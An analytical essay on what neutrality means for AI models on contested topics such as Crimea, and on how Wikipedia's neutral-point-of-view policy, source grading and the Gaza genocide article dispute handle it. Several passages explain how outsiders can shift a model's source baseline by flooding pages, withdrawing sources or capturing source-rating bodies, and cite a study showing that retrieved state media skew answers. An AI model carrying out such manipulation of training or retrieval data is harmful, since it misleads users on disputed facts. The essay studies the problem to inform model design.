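# Neutral point of view for AI models when the sources are contested

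## What neutrality can mean for a model trained on disputed sources

People ask language models, which learn to write from very large amounts of text, about contested subjects such as wars and borders. The companies that build these models generally want them to answer such questions neutrally. Wikipedia has had a rule for this since its early days, called neutral point of view (NPOV), which requires articles to represent the significant published views fairly, in proportion and without editorial bias. A rule like this depends on published sources, and people can add sources, remove them or change who vouches for them.

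Crimea, the Black Sea peninsula that passed from Ukrainian to Russian control in 2014, shows why neutrality is difficult. Russian state media stress Russia's control on the ground, while Ukrainian state media stress Ukraine's legal sovereignty. Li, Haider and colleagues found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media in model training data, that in English, Russian outlets write that the peninsula "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian ones that Russia "annexed" it. Both accounts have some basis in fact. Russian officials run the peninsula, and in March 2014 the United Nations General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity within its recognised borders. A model that learned about Crimea only from one country's outlets would have an incomplete account and no sign that anything was missing.

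### From web page to answer

Text gets into an answer either through training, months before the question, or through retrieval, which fetches documents after the question is asked.

Training starts with a crawl, in which software follows links across the web and copies the pages it finds. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of these pages, which supplied most of the first-stage training text for the open model that *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. Outsiders have a great deal of power over what a crawl collects, because anyone can put up pages for a crawler to find, and any site owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. In 2025, 9.5% of the websites surveyed in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) turned away Common Crawl's crawler.

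Developers then discard most of the crawl. For *Olmo 3*, simple rules about features such as boilerplate phrases and stray numbers removed 76% of the pool, and an English-language filter removed another 2.5%. Other developers add filters based on meaning. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a classifier that detects material prohibited by the developer's policy, the removal of near-identical copies, and further models that judge quality. Removing copies reduces the most obvious repetition, though reworded articles will often get through.

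Developers decide what to filter from training data, but they may rely on other people's judgments. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), on a multilingual model, describes special filtering of Russian-language text to deal with state propaganda. Part of its justification is that Latvia's media regulator had already restricted domains linked to Russian state-controlled media. People who shape a regulator's list, or any other public rating of news sites, may therefore have some influence over what a model is trained on without dealing with the developer.

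A model trains on a body of text called the corpus. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next piece of text well, and claims that recur across many pages tend to affect the model more than claims that appear once. Outsiders normally have no access to this step, but they can influence it earlier through the pages that enter the corpus.

A second round of training teaches the model how to behave. The developer shows it examples of good answers, or has people or other models grade its answers, and adjusts it towards the ones that score well. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that both the training data and the people who grade answers can introduce bias, often by accident and sometimes on purpose. Outsiders can influence the model through hired graders. Governments and customers can also press the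 company to change its grading rules.

Retrieval skips all of this because the system searches for documents when the question arrives, and the model writes its answer with them in its context. A page published this morning can therefore affect an answer this afternoon. Site owners can often set separate rules for training and retrieval, because companies run different crawlers for the two. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists Anthropic's ClaudeBot as a crawler for training data, but a single setting, Google-Extended, governs both training and live use for Google's Gemini. Sites are somewhat more open to live use. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that only 6.5% blocked the crawler that OpenAI sends out at a user's request, and 6.1% blocked Anthropic's.

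Li and colleagues gave four models 720 queries about 251 disputed territories and varied what the models could retrieve. Articles from a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and meant for foreign readers. Retrieved articles can influence current systems in the same way, but the models tested all dated from 2024, so the size of the effect today is an open question.

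### Four things "neutral" can mean

Suppose a user asks whether Crimea is part of Russia. A model that is trying to be neutral could do any of these:

- Take no side. It replies that the status of Crimea is in dispute and that it has no position.
- Give each side equal room. It sets out the Russian claim in one paragraph and the Ukrainian claim in another of the same length.
- Give each side room in proportion to its support in good sources. If those sources mostly treat Crimea as Ukrainian territory under occupation, most of the answer does too, and the Russian claim gets a sentence or two.
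- State what the evidence shows. Russia has governed the peninsula since 2014, and a large majority of the states that voted for or against the 2014 resolution backed Ukraine's borders.

A model can't give all four answers at once, and each has something wrong with it.

Taking no side on Crimea withholds a fact that neither Russia nor Ukraine disputes, which is that Russia runs it. Fisher and colleagues distinguish two ways of taking no side. Refusal is declining to answer, and avoidance is offering something related instead, as when a model asked how much of a budget should go to schools replies with the ages of schoolchildren. Both help the model avoid controversy, but they withhold information the user might have needed (their example is a minority group trying to learn its rights). They also argue that declining to take a position favours whichever side is already stronger. Russia is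 the stronger side in Crimea, at least on the ground.

Giving each view equal room resembles what Fisher and colleagues call reasonable pluralism, which means presenting every reasonable viewpoint. They take the phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague, so someone still has to decide which views qualify. Even then, equal paragraphs can create false balance by making two views look equally supported when one has more support in the sources. For example, a reader could not tell from the two Crimea paragraphs that the vote went 100 to 11.

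Proportion deals with that problem and is central to Wikipedia's approach, which gives each view "due weight", meaning attention in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. A reliable source is one that a stated procedure accepts as fit to support a claim. That procedure matters a great deal. In the English-language material that Li and colleagues compared, articles from Russian state-controlled outlets outnumbered Ukrainian ones by about fifty to one. Weighting views by page count would therefore favor the wording that Crimea "rejoined" Russia. Counting only vetted sources may well reverse that result, so disputes over neutrality should focus on the vetting procedure.

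A model can answer the question of who governs Crimea neutrally by stating the evidence. It is harder to do this for the question of whose territory Crimea legally is, because the evidence consists of treaties, votes and legal opinions, and an answer has to rely on someone's reading of them. The model also has no evidence of its own about Crimea, only documents.

The retrieval experiment gives a small measurement of how these aims conflict. When the models drew on the pooled state media of all the claimants to a territory, their answers were more consistent across languages than when each query drew on one country's outlets, but less accurate when judged against Wikipedia, the standard of fact that Li and colleagues used. The accuracy score therefore depends on that choice of source.

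*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts how the political philosopher John Rawls divided neutrality into three senses: a neutral procedure, neutral aims (the state does nothing intended to favour one view of the good life) and neutral effects (nothing the state does leaves one view better placed than another). Rawls thought that the three could not all be achieved together and that neutrality of effect was "undoubtedly impossible", since any set of institutions helps some ways of life to spread. Fisher and colleagues conclude that a fully neutral AI is impossible too, but their title is stronger than what a developer needs to take from the argument. Their reasoning shows that no answer is neutral in every sense and leaves open how well an answer can do in one chosen sense. Fisher and colleagues accept this, since they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter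 of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it.

### The source baseline and how it moves

Judging how much support a view has means comparing it with a set of sources, called the source baseline. Proportionate neutrality depends on this baseline openly, and the other kinds of neutrality depend on it less visibly. Giving each side equal room requires a list of the sides, stating the evidence requires documents, and even a model that takes no side has to learn from some source that a question is in dispute.

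There are three ways to move a baseline. Flooding adds many pages that serve one side. Withdrawal removes sources, either because someone deletes or censors them or because their owners block crawlers. Capture leaves the pages alone but takes control of the people or the procedure that decide which sources count. Examples would be a faction taking over the administration of a small Wikipedia edition, or a government packing the board of a body that rates news outlets. Capture is probably the hardest to spot from outside, because the resulting articles still cite sources that the official procedure approves.

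A baseline can also move without anyone trying to influence AI. Li and colleagues divided state media into outlets under government editorial control and editorially independent ones, such as the BBC, and counted both in English web crawls. The controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly in two jumps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones held steady. This had the effect of flooding, but it happened six years before ChatGPT, and the obvious audience was human. From late 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled ones changed far less, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out of crawling. This was withdrawal, and the publishers who opted out were almost certainly not trying to promote government-controlled news. State media of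 both kinds made up well under 1% of all the English pages.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tracked the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites from September 2023 to May 2025 and found that the reputable sites steadily disallowed more AI crawlers. Money is part of the reason for some outlets. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found some that disallowed the popular AI crawlers except for one whose owner had a licensing agreement with them. These decisions make sense for each publisher, but together they reduce the amount of careful reporting that crawlers can freely collect, and they leave different companies' models with different baselines for the same question.

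Censorship also skews the sources, and more deliberately, though governments usually aim it at their own citizens. *TildeOpen LLM* makes this argument about Russian-language pages. On topics where Russian law suppresses other views, most of what a crawler finds reflects a single state-endorsed position, so agreement among those pages is weak evidence of what Russian speakers think. A developer who trains on the pages unfiltered accepts the censor's baseline. Filtering seems better here, but it replaces that baseline with the developer's own judgment about sources, and the developer has to defend the choice of what to remove. A developer with worse motives could use the same kind of filter against independent media.

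### Why a model specification has to choose

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as "our public description of how we want our models to behave" in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). Its principles include firm limits, defaults that apply unless someone asks for something else, and guidance for grey areas. According to *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), each section has a level of authority, and the section with the higher level prevails in a conflict. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and tests them against it. The document matters mostly in later training, where graders need a description of a good answer before they can reward one.

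OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the general argument that intelligence can often stand in for detailed rules in mathematics, but that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" when values are at stake. The Crimea answers suggest that this applies to neutrality too. A more capable model faces the same four options as a weaker one, and knowing more about Crimea doesn't tell it whether the user should get equal paragraphs or proportionate ones.

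Leaving the choice open causes measurable problems. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of twelve models from four companies on more than 300,000 generated user requests, each of which set two worthwhile values against each other. Another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Five of the twelve were OpenAI models, whose common standard was the Model Spec. Three language models judged their answers and found a problem with all five on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, compared with 5.1% of requests that split the five models. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, in large part because they interpreted the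 same principles differently.

Those requests covered all kinds of values, not just political ones, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem should carry over. If a specification asks for both balance and accuracy without saying which takes priority on a question like Crimea, individual graders will decide case by case, and nobody outside the company will be able to see their decisions.

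Neutrality can mean different things for different questions. A specification could tell the model to state the evidence when facts settle a question and to give each view proportionate space when people disagree over values. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing a technique to suit the question, but acknowledge that it is rigid and reflects its designers' biases. Questions about Crimea would be hard to classify with any such tree, because users combine factual and legal questions in a single sentence. Someone also has to decide which questions count as settled. The natural test is whether the sources agree, but enough new pages on one side can make a settled question look open.

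## Wikipedia's neutrality policy and how it assigns weight

English Wikipedia's editors adopted their Neutral Point of View (NPOV) policy in February 2001, within weeks of the site's launch. It was the first policy they wrote, as the Wikipedia editor Risker (2026) recounts in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*. Three policies now govern what an article may contain: NPOV, verifiability (readers can check claims against published sources), and a ban on original research. Editors may not override NPOV by consensus, but they must agree on how to apply it, often one sentence at a time. Most of their arguments are about how to apply it.

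*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) divides the policy into tone and due weight. Four of its five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. Johnson and colleagues stress that NPOV requires an impartial summary of the sources, which may themselves lean heavily one way. If nearly every reliable source on a politician is harsh, a neutral article will be fairly harsh too.

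### How much room a view gets

To assign due weight, an editor has to work out which views appear in the reliable sources on a dispute and how prominent each one is there. A view's popularity elsewhere doesn't count. If half of a country believes that a vaccine causes some disease but the medical literature finds no link, the article should follow the literature, even if most of its editors share the popular belief.

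Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales offered a rough test in 2003 that is still part of the policy. If a majority holds a view, commonly accepted reference works will support it. If a significant minority holds it, an editor can easily name prominent adherents. If only a tiny minority holds it, it doesn't belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article about the view itself, even if it is true and the editor can prove it. This rule suits Wikipedia because its editors are mostly anonymous volunteers, who can check what others have published but are badly placed to judge proofs. It also means that when the published consensus is wrong, Wikipedia will be slow to correct the error.

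Editors can give a view too much weight through word count, depth of detail, prominent placement, pictures, or what they put side by side. The article on the Earth doesn't mention the people who believe today that it is flat, but the article on the flat Earth can cover the idea's history at length, as long as readers can tell that scientists have rejected it. Editors should identify pseudoscience clearly and explain how experts have responded to it. They can leave out a fringe claim where including it would make it look more respectable than it is.

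The policy's example of false balance is a sentence in which Simon Wiesenthal calls the Holocaust a program of extermination and David Irving disputes this. The sentence is accurate, since Irving did dispute it, but naming one person on each side makes a tiny fringe look evenly matched with the overwhelming majority of historians. Roughly equal treatment is right only when reputable sources contradict one another and are about equally prominent. Editors should then describe both positions, preferably using sources that describe the disagreement without taking part in it.

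Wikipedia's policy gives no formula for assigning weight. Johnson and colleagues consider due weight just as important as tone but often much harder to assess. A researcher would have to extract an article's claims, decide whether to compare them with the sources the editors chose or some other set, and estimate how prominent each claim is in those sources. Most quantitative studies measure only tone.

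Tone is easier to check than weight. Editors prefer "said" to "claimed", which can suggest that the speaker is lying. They try to work criticism into the main account, because a separate section for it can make the rest of the article look undisputed. They can keep loaded names that are widely used, such as "Boston Massacre", because readers recognise them.

### Wikipedia's voice and other people's

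A Wikipedia article can state a claim outright, which editors call writing in Wikipedia's voice, or attribute it to someone. Facts that reliable sources don't contest go in Wikipedia's voice. Writing "scientists believe that the Earth is round" would break the policy because the attribution makes a settled fact look doubtful. Editors must attribute opinions, however many people share them, and they treat factual assertions on which reliable sources seriously conflict the same way.

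The attribution has to name someone. "Many people think John Doe is the best baseball player" fails because it doesn't identify those people. The editor could quote particular commentators, or replace the opinion with a fact that supports it, such as Doe's batting average over several seasons.

How Wikipedia can describe Russia's control of Crimea depends on the sources. It can say "Russia has administered Crimea since 2014" in its own voice, since neither side denies it. "Crimea rejoined Russia" needs to be attributed to the people who describe it that way. "Russia annexed Crimea" would also need attribution if reliable sources were split over the word. If the only outlets that rejected it were ones that editors had already judged unreliable, their objections wouldn't count as a serious conflict, and the article could say "annexed" outright. Wales's 2025 objection to the article on genocide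 in Gaza centred on the same choice between attributing a claim and stating it outright.

### The rules about sources

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors may add a fact only after a reliable source has published it, even if they are certain of it. Quotations, contentious material about living people, and anything another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge need a citation beside them. Anyone may remove such material if the citation is missing. The policy takes priority over Wikipedia's guidelines on sources where they conflict. Editors may cite publications with a poor record of fact-checking, little editorial oversight or a conflict of interest only for statements about themselves.

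The ban on original research stops editors from adding their own conclusions, including ones they reach by combining sources. For example, an editor could cite the 2014 United Nations vote on Ukraine's borders and a later vote with a different tally, but couldn't add that support for Ukraine had changed unless a published source already contained that conclusion.

Editors treat bias and unreliability as separate faults. A source is biased if it presents one viewpoint and unreliable if it gets facts wrong. A government press office is biased, for example, but Johnson and colleagues point out that it is probably a very good source for the government's position. Editors are supposed to balance biased sources against one another rather than exclude them for bias alone.

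Because reliability depends on the claim, Wikipedia has no master list of approved sources. It has a public summary of past arguments, and Wikipedia's perennial sources list covers only outlets that editors have discussed repeatedly. The page has the status of information, not policy. It sorts sources into these grades:

- Generally reliable: outlets with a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking, such as *The New York Times* and Al Jazeera.
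- No consensus: outlets that editors judge case by case. The Salon entry in Wikipedia's perennial sources list asks editors to attribute what the magazine publishes, because they consider it opinionated.
- Generally unreliable: outlets that editors should normally avoid, such as The Daily Wire on the right and Daily Kos on the left.
- Deprecated: outlets that editors may not generally cite for facts. Russia's state broadcaster RT is one. The American political site Occupy Democrats is another, though its entry in Wikipedia's perennial sources list still allows editors to cite it for opinions that they attribute.
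- Blacklisted: sites that the software stops editors from linking to, mostly because of spam.

Many grades apply only to certain dates or subjects. Johnson and colleagues give the examples of HuffPost, which editors accept on subjects other than politics, and the technology site CNET, which they consider generally reliable only before October 2020. CNET's lowest grade covers the period after it started publishing AI-generated articles.

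Other language editions make their own judgments about sources, and these can differ widely. English Wikipedia's editors have deprecated several Iranian state outlets that Persian Wikipedia relies on heavily.

### From a discussion to a grade: the *Daily Mail*

Anyone who wants to change a source's grade can raise it on a public noticeboard. For a larger decision, an editor starts a request for comment, a formal discussion open to the whole community. According to Wikipedia's article about the list, the result comes from consensus, and editors jokingly call their contributions "not-votes". An editor who took no part usually closes the discussion by summarizing the outcome, and is supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count votes.

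The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, was the first source that Wikipedia editors deprecated. In the request for comment, which ended in February 2017, supporters of a ban cited the paper's "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication", as quoted on Wikipedia's deprecated sources page. Opponents argued that the paper was reliable on some subjects and may have been more reliable in the past.

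The closing statement, reproduced in The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*, judged the *Mail* generally unreliable and prohibited most citations of it, especially where better sources existed. Editors could no longer use its coverage to show that a subject deserved an article. The statement also called for a software filter to warn anyone who tried to cite the paper. Editors can still cite the *Mail* as a source on itself.

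The effect on articles builds gradually as editors replace old citations. Johnson and colleagues report that, across English Wikipedia, the median time a citation survives falls to about a third once editors judge its source unreliable. A claim that appears only in the *Mail* now carries almost no weight in an article, and a view that the *Mail* shares with better newspapers has to get its weight from them.

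*The Times* complained in an editorial that the decision seemed to be based more on dislike of the *Mail*'s opinions than on concerns about accuracy. Wikipedia editors discussed the *Mail* again in 2018 and kept the ban. Later proposals to deprecate other sources usually use the wording of the 2017 decision.

Editors have changed other grades too. They rated Fox News generally reliable in 2010, despite considering it biased, but by 2024 they rated it generally unreliable on politics and science. Editors also corrected a procedural mistake in grading the Ukrainian channel 112 Ukraine. According to its entry in Wikipedia's perennial sources list, they deprecated it in 2019 as part of a batch of sources linked to Russian disinformation. In 2020 someone pointed out that nobody had discussed the channel. A new discussion followed, and its grade is now "generally unreliable", one step milder than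 deprecation.

Requests for comment have critics inside the movement too. An essay in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, traces the format to software engineers, who used it to collect expert feedback on technical standards that had something close to a correct answer. The essay calls the way many Wikimedia policy discussions work in practice "unsatisfactory". Another editor, commenting under Risker's article, wrote that consensus-building "often ends up as a vote". If so, the outcome depends heavily on who takes part.

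### Who decides, and how to appeal

| Decision | Who makes it | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording and weight in an article | Editors of that article, on its talk page | Ask for outside opinions through a noticeboard or a request for comment |
| A source's grade | Editors at the noticeboard or in a request for comment | Ask for a review of the closing summary, or open a new discussion later |
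| A restriction on an editor or page in a contentious topic | One uninvolved administrator, or several acting together | Go to that administrator, then a noticeboard, then the Arbitration Committee |
| Which topics count as contentious | The Arbitration Committee | Ask the Committee to amend its decision |

No one outside Wikipedia's community of editors hears appeals about sources. In 2024 editors downgraded the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish civil rights group, to "generally unreliable" as a source on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected, and the Wikimedia Foundation replied that it doesn't intervene in how the community classifies sources.

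The Arbitration Committee is a panel of editors that the community elects to deal with serious misconduct. It can designate a subject as a contentious topic, which gives administrators extra powers. Wikipedia's contentious topics procedure lists, among others, the Arab–Israeli conflict, climate change, American politics since 1992, and Eastern Europe, which would include Crimea. In these areas, a single administrator with no stake in the dispute can restrict what an editor may do, lock a page, limit how often editors undo one another's changes, or cap how much each person writes in a discussion. A group of administrators can impose any other reasonable measure they think necessary.

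To win a formal appeal, an editor needs a clear consensus of uninvolved administrators or editors at the relevant noticeboard, or a majority of the Committee. The noticeboards should lift a restriction if imposing it broke the rules, if it wasn't reasonably necessary at the time, or if it is no longer necessary. The Committee defers more to administrators and generally steps in only if one of them broke the procedure or used discretion unreasonably, or if the circumstances are compelling. After a year, any administrator can lift a restriction that another administrator imposed alone.

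These powers cover conduct. The enforcement noticeboard doesn't handle disagreements about content, and no official on Wikipedia can rule that an article is neutral. Arbitration affects content indirectly, because excluding some editors from a topic changes who is left to form the consensus.

### What research has found

Johnson and colleagues wrote their recommendations because they thought researchers often misunderstood the policy. Their main advice is that researchers should explain their choice of baseline, because no neutral body of knowledge exists to compare Wikipedia with. A study of recent events might use news reports, while one of a historical topic might use textbooks. Researchers should also distinguish between bias in the news media and bias that editors add through their choice of sources. The remedies differ, since editors can't fix a lack of newspaper coverage.

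They also warn against relying on one commercial rating of news outlets. Such ratings often measure partisanship, which Wikipedia's editors don't treat as unreliability, and they omit many sources. In one study of 29 million citations in English Wikipedia, only 16.6% could be matched to a score for political leaning and 10.4% to a reliability rating. The perennial sources list also has gaps, and another study found that only 23% of articles cited even one source on it. For most articles, nobody has publicly graded the sources, so whoever is editing has to judge them.

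The findings on neutrality are fairly encouraging, at least for American politics on English Wikipedia. Bias there fell steadily over the first ten years, mainly because editors created missing articles. Slanted articles tended to attract editors with opposing views, and the most biased contributors tended to leave. In a study that surveyed editors about their views, politically mixed groups also produced better articles, but only 118 of the 500 editors contacted replied. The bias research measured slant by counting politically loaded phrases, and 60% of the articles about American politics contained none.

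These results come from a very large edition whose editors disagree with one another, and they may not apply to small ones. Only 126 of the more than 300 language editions had a formal NPOV policy when Johnson and colleagues counted. In June 2026 a working group proposed a short global standard that smaller editions could adopt, because their volunteers had said they lacked the time and experience to write their own. Risker reports that under the draft, as under the English policy, editors cannot override neutrality by consensus. Small communities would still have to apply the standard by consensus, with far fewer people to notice if one faction took over.

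### The case against reliability and consensus

In UTS's *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"*, Heather Ford, a communications professor at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), criticised a draft of the recommendations. She draws on the researcher Nathaniel Tkacz, who has argued that there are always different ways to represent a topic. People can dispute which sources are reliable and what those sources agree on. If that is right, NPOV turns the disagreement about Crimea into one about newspapers and historians without settling it.

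Ford also thinks the draft treated unresolved questions as settled. The draft presented Wikipedia as growing more neutral over time, although political fights and nationalist editing have made some articles worse. It also left politics and state influence off its list of factors that shape neutrality. In a longer essay, *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality*, published by the Institute of Network Cultures, she objects that researchers would be judging Wikipedia by its own definition of neutrality. She adds that the Foundation influences content through its grants and research funding, even though its staff don't write the articles.

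Johnson and colleagues' published version addresses some of this. It distinguishes NPOV from neutrality in general, acknowledges that language editions interpret the policy differently, and cites a feminist critique of it. It also says that editors decide reliability in context and can reopen those decisions. The draft told researchers to "always" share their findings with the Wikimedia research community, but the final heading omits "always". The published version still advises researchers to ask whether what they publish will make Wikipedia "weaker or stronger", which is an odd question for independent researchers.

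Both sides have a point about the definition. Johnson and colleagues are right that anyone who wants to know whether editors follow the policy has to use the policy's definition, but that doesn't settle whether the policy is good. Tkacz's argument doesn't show that every choice of sources is equally good, and Ford says plainly that some ways of representing reality are better than others. In reply, Wikipedia can offer a public record of how editors made each choice and a way to reverse it. These are much more valuable when many people with different views take part.

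Some critics prefer an older rule. Wikipedia's other co-founder, Larry Sanger, quotes his 2002 draft of the policy, under which an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* (2026), argues that editors gradually changed the meaning of neutrality after they began in 2005 to discourage "undue weight" for discredited ideas. The wording has changed, but Sanger's version, taken literally, would prevent an article from saying that astronomers are right and people who think the Earth is flat are wrong.

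### What a model's answer lacks

A reader who doubts a sentence in Wikipedia's article on Crimea can follow the footnote, look for the source on the public list and read the discussion behind its grade. The edit history shows who changed the wording and when, and the talk page often shows why. Johnson and colleagues explain that an edit can be misleading without this context. For example, deleting a passage about a controversy may look like censorship to a reader who hasn't seen on the talk page that editors were moving it to its own article.

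A model that answers from its training alone can't list its sources, so a user can't find out which documents led it to write "annexed". Retrieval helps, because the model can link to the pages it used, but the links don't show which pages it passed over or why it gave one more weight than another. Wikipedia is in the training data of most commercial models, which is one reason Johnson and colleagues urge caution about using models to judge its neutrality. A model may therefore repeat wording that Wikipedia editors argued over for months without mentioning the dispute.

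Corrections also work differently. When Wikipedia editors downgrade an outlet, they can search for every article that cites it and replace the citations. A model that has learned from the outlet keeps what it learned until the developer trains it again. A user who thinks an answer gives the Russian claim too much weight can complain to the company, but can't check an edit history for changes or argue the point with other users on a talk page.

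## The dispute over Wikipedia's article on genocide in Gaza

In November 2025 Jimmy Wales publicly criticised an English Wikipedia article titled "Gaza genocide", which states outright that Israel is committing genocide. He thought it should report the accusation and the denials without endorsing either. Editors replied that they had already applied the neutrality policy and it supported their wording. Both sides cited the same policy and mostly agreed about who had said what, so they were arguing about how the policy works.

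The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Israel denies committing genocide. It says it aimed to destroy Hamas, the Palestinian militant group that attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and to free the hostages Hamas took.

### How editors reached the title and the opening

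An editor created the article in December 2023 under the title "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza", according to a draft history in The Signpost. Within a week, an administrator restricted it to experienced editors under the rules for contentious topics.

In May 2024 editors began discussing a new title. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Gaza Genocide”* (2024) lists the three options as "Gaza genocide question", "Gaza genocide accusation" and "Gaza genocide". Editors compiled a survey of what scholars and other experts had written. Supporters of "Gaza genocide" argued that it was the most common term in reliable sources and that scholars had reached a consensus. Among other evidence, they cited a Brookings Institution poll of Middle East scholars, in which a third called Israel's actions genocide and 41% called them "major war crimes akin to genocide".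 The poll is fairly weak evidence of a consensus, since most of the scholars didn't choose "genocide".

Opponents of the title cited a Wikipedia rule against titles that pass judgment, as well as academics who rejected the charge of genocide. Supporters answered that a title only names a topic. Wikipedia has an article called "Extraterrestrial life", for example, without asserting that any exists.

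Joe Roe, an archaeologist who hadn't taken part in the discussion, closed it in July. He counted about 32 editors for "Gaza genocide", 26 for "accusation" and 23 for "question". Some editors had backed more than one option, and he later put the split at around 31 for "Gaza genocide" and 27 for the alternatives. He gave less weight to comments that simply denied there was a genocide, because they didn't cite policy, and found a "rough consensus" for "Gaza genocide". A former editor complained to the Jewish Journal that "whoever has the numbers decides what the scholarly consensus is". The complaint has some force because the split was so close.

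Roe's decision covered only the title. The opening sentence still attributed the accusation of genocide against Israel to experts, governments, United Nations agencies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

Over the following year, more organisations endorsed the accusation. *Denial of Gaza Genocide by Wikipedia Founders* (2025), an open letter from the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) and dozens of other groups, lists many of them. Amnesty International concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide. Human Rights Watch used different wording that month, finding Israeli authorities responsible for extermination and "acts of genocide". The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem followed in July 2025, the International Association of Genocide Scholars in August, and a UN commission of inquiry on 16 September. The letter is advocacy and lists no dissenting scholars,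 but it shows how much the published record had changed since Roe's decision.

Editors reopened the question of wording on 30 July 2025 and removed the attribution on 21 September, five days after the UN commission's report. The margin was more than two to one, according to JNS's *‘Dangerous’ for Wikipedia to present Gaza ‘genocide’ as fact, Jewish groups say*. The new opening defined the Gaza genocide as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel. The American Jewish Committee told JNS that Wikipedia was presenting a reckless charge as fact when many genocide scholars disagreed with it.

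### Wales objects and the editors answer

After further disputes, an administrator locked the page on 28 October so that only administrators could edit it. Some early news reports said Wales had locked it, but Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) later corrected this.

In *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (2026), the journalist Claire Wilmot recounts a CNN interview that Wales gave while promoting a book about trust. Walter Isaacson read him the article's opening, and Wales called it "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a long time".

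On 2 November, the day before the interview aired, Wales posted a statement on the article's talk page. He was leading a working group on neutrality but said he was writing in a personal capacity. He suggested that the article open by saying that multiple governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected the characterization of Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide". He also asked editors to separate facts about conduct and casualties from the legal question of what to call them.

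The first editor to reply called this a bad-faith reading of the community's work, which had taken dozens of hours of discussion and several formal requests for comment. Another told Wales to "show your homework" and pointed out that he was "just an editor" (Wales has no special authority over articles). The editor Hemiauchenia asked why Wikipedia should weigh the views of largely impartial UN bodies and human rights scholars equally with those of obviously partisan commentators and governments. The Signpost quotes Wales's reply: "Because that's what neutrality demands". He said that major governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the issue, and that Wikipedia's job was to document the debate.

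In late 2026 the article still opens with the same definition, then lists the bodies that have recognised the genocide "in either a legal or scholarly sense". Israel's denial comes in the fourth paragraph, which also describes an increasing consensus among scholars of genocide and international law, with some academics and countries disagreeing. Editors have also added the claim to other articles. Heller's *Wikipedia's Israel page now unequivocally states Jewish state is 'committing genocide'* reports that on 11 December 2025 an editor added to the introduction of the article on Israel that the country is "committing genocide".

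### The case for each wording

The policy's text supports Wales on one important point. Editors can't override neutrality by consensus, so neither the hours they spent nor the two-to-one vote can show that the wording is neutral. Readers would also lose very little if the article attributed the finding, because they would still learn what the UN commission and the genocide scholars concluded, and would see straight away that others disagree. Another reason for caution is that South Africa's genocide case against Israel is before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which probably won't decide it before 2029. An encyclopedia that states the finding as fact now takes a position on a question that the court is still considering.

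The editors can answer that due weight depends on reliable sources and that political power doesn't make a source reliable. A government accused of genocide has an obvious reason to deny it, and its allies have diplomatic reasons to agree. Their statements establish what their positions are but are poor evidence about what happened. If a powerful government's denial were enough to make a finding "contested", governments could keep almost any accusation against them out of Wikipedia's voice. The editors can also point to their restraint in keeping the attribution in 2024, when the evidence of expert agreement was thinner, and dropping it after the expert bodies had reported.

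Wales's suggested sentence leaves out which bodies accept the description, which reject it, and how many are on each side, so a reader might assume that they are evenly split. Wikipedia's policy warns against both vague attribution and false balance. He could fix this by naming the main bodies and stating what most specialists think, while still attributing the conclusion.

The weakest argument on the editors' side is in the CAIR letter, which compares Wales's approach to giving a platform to people who believe the Earth is flat. No comparable group of academics defends a flat Earth, whereas even the current article mentions academic dissent on Gaza. The letter's comparison with the Armenian genocide is more useful, because Turkey still denies that genocide and most historians don't treat the denial as a reason for doubt.

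### Where they disagree

Wales and the editors both accept that sources differ in quality. Wales told Isaacson that a peer-reviewed medical paper should carry more weight on Wikipedia than a claim in a tabloid. They disagree about whose judgments count when the subject is a war. Wales includes governments and analysts among the parties whose disagreement makes the question open. His critics rely on scholars, UN investigators and human rights organisations, and treat a government's view only as evidence of that government's position.

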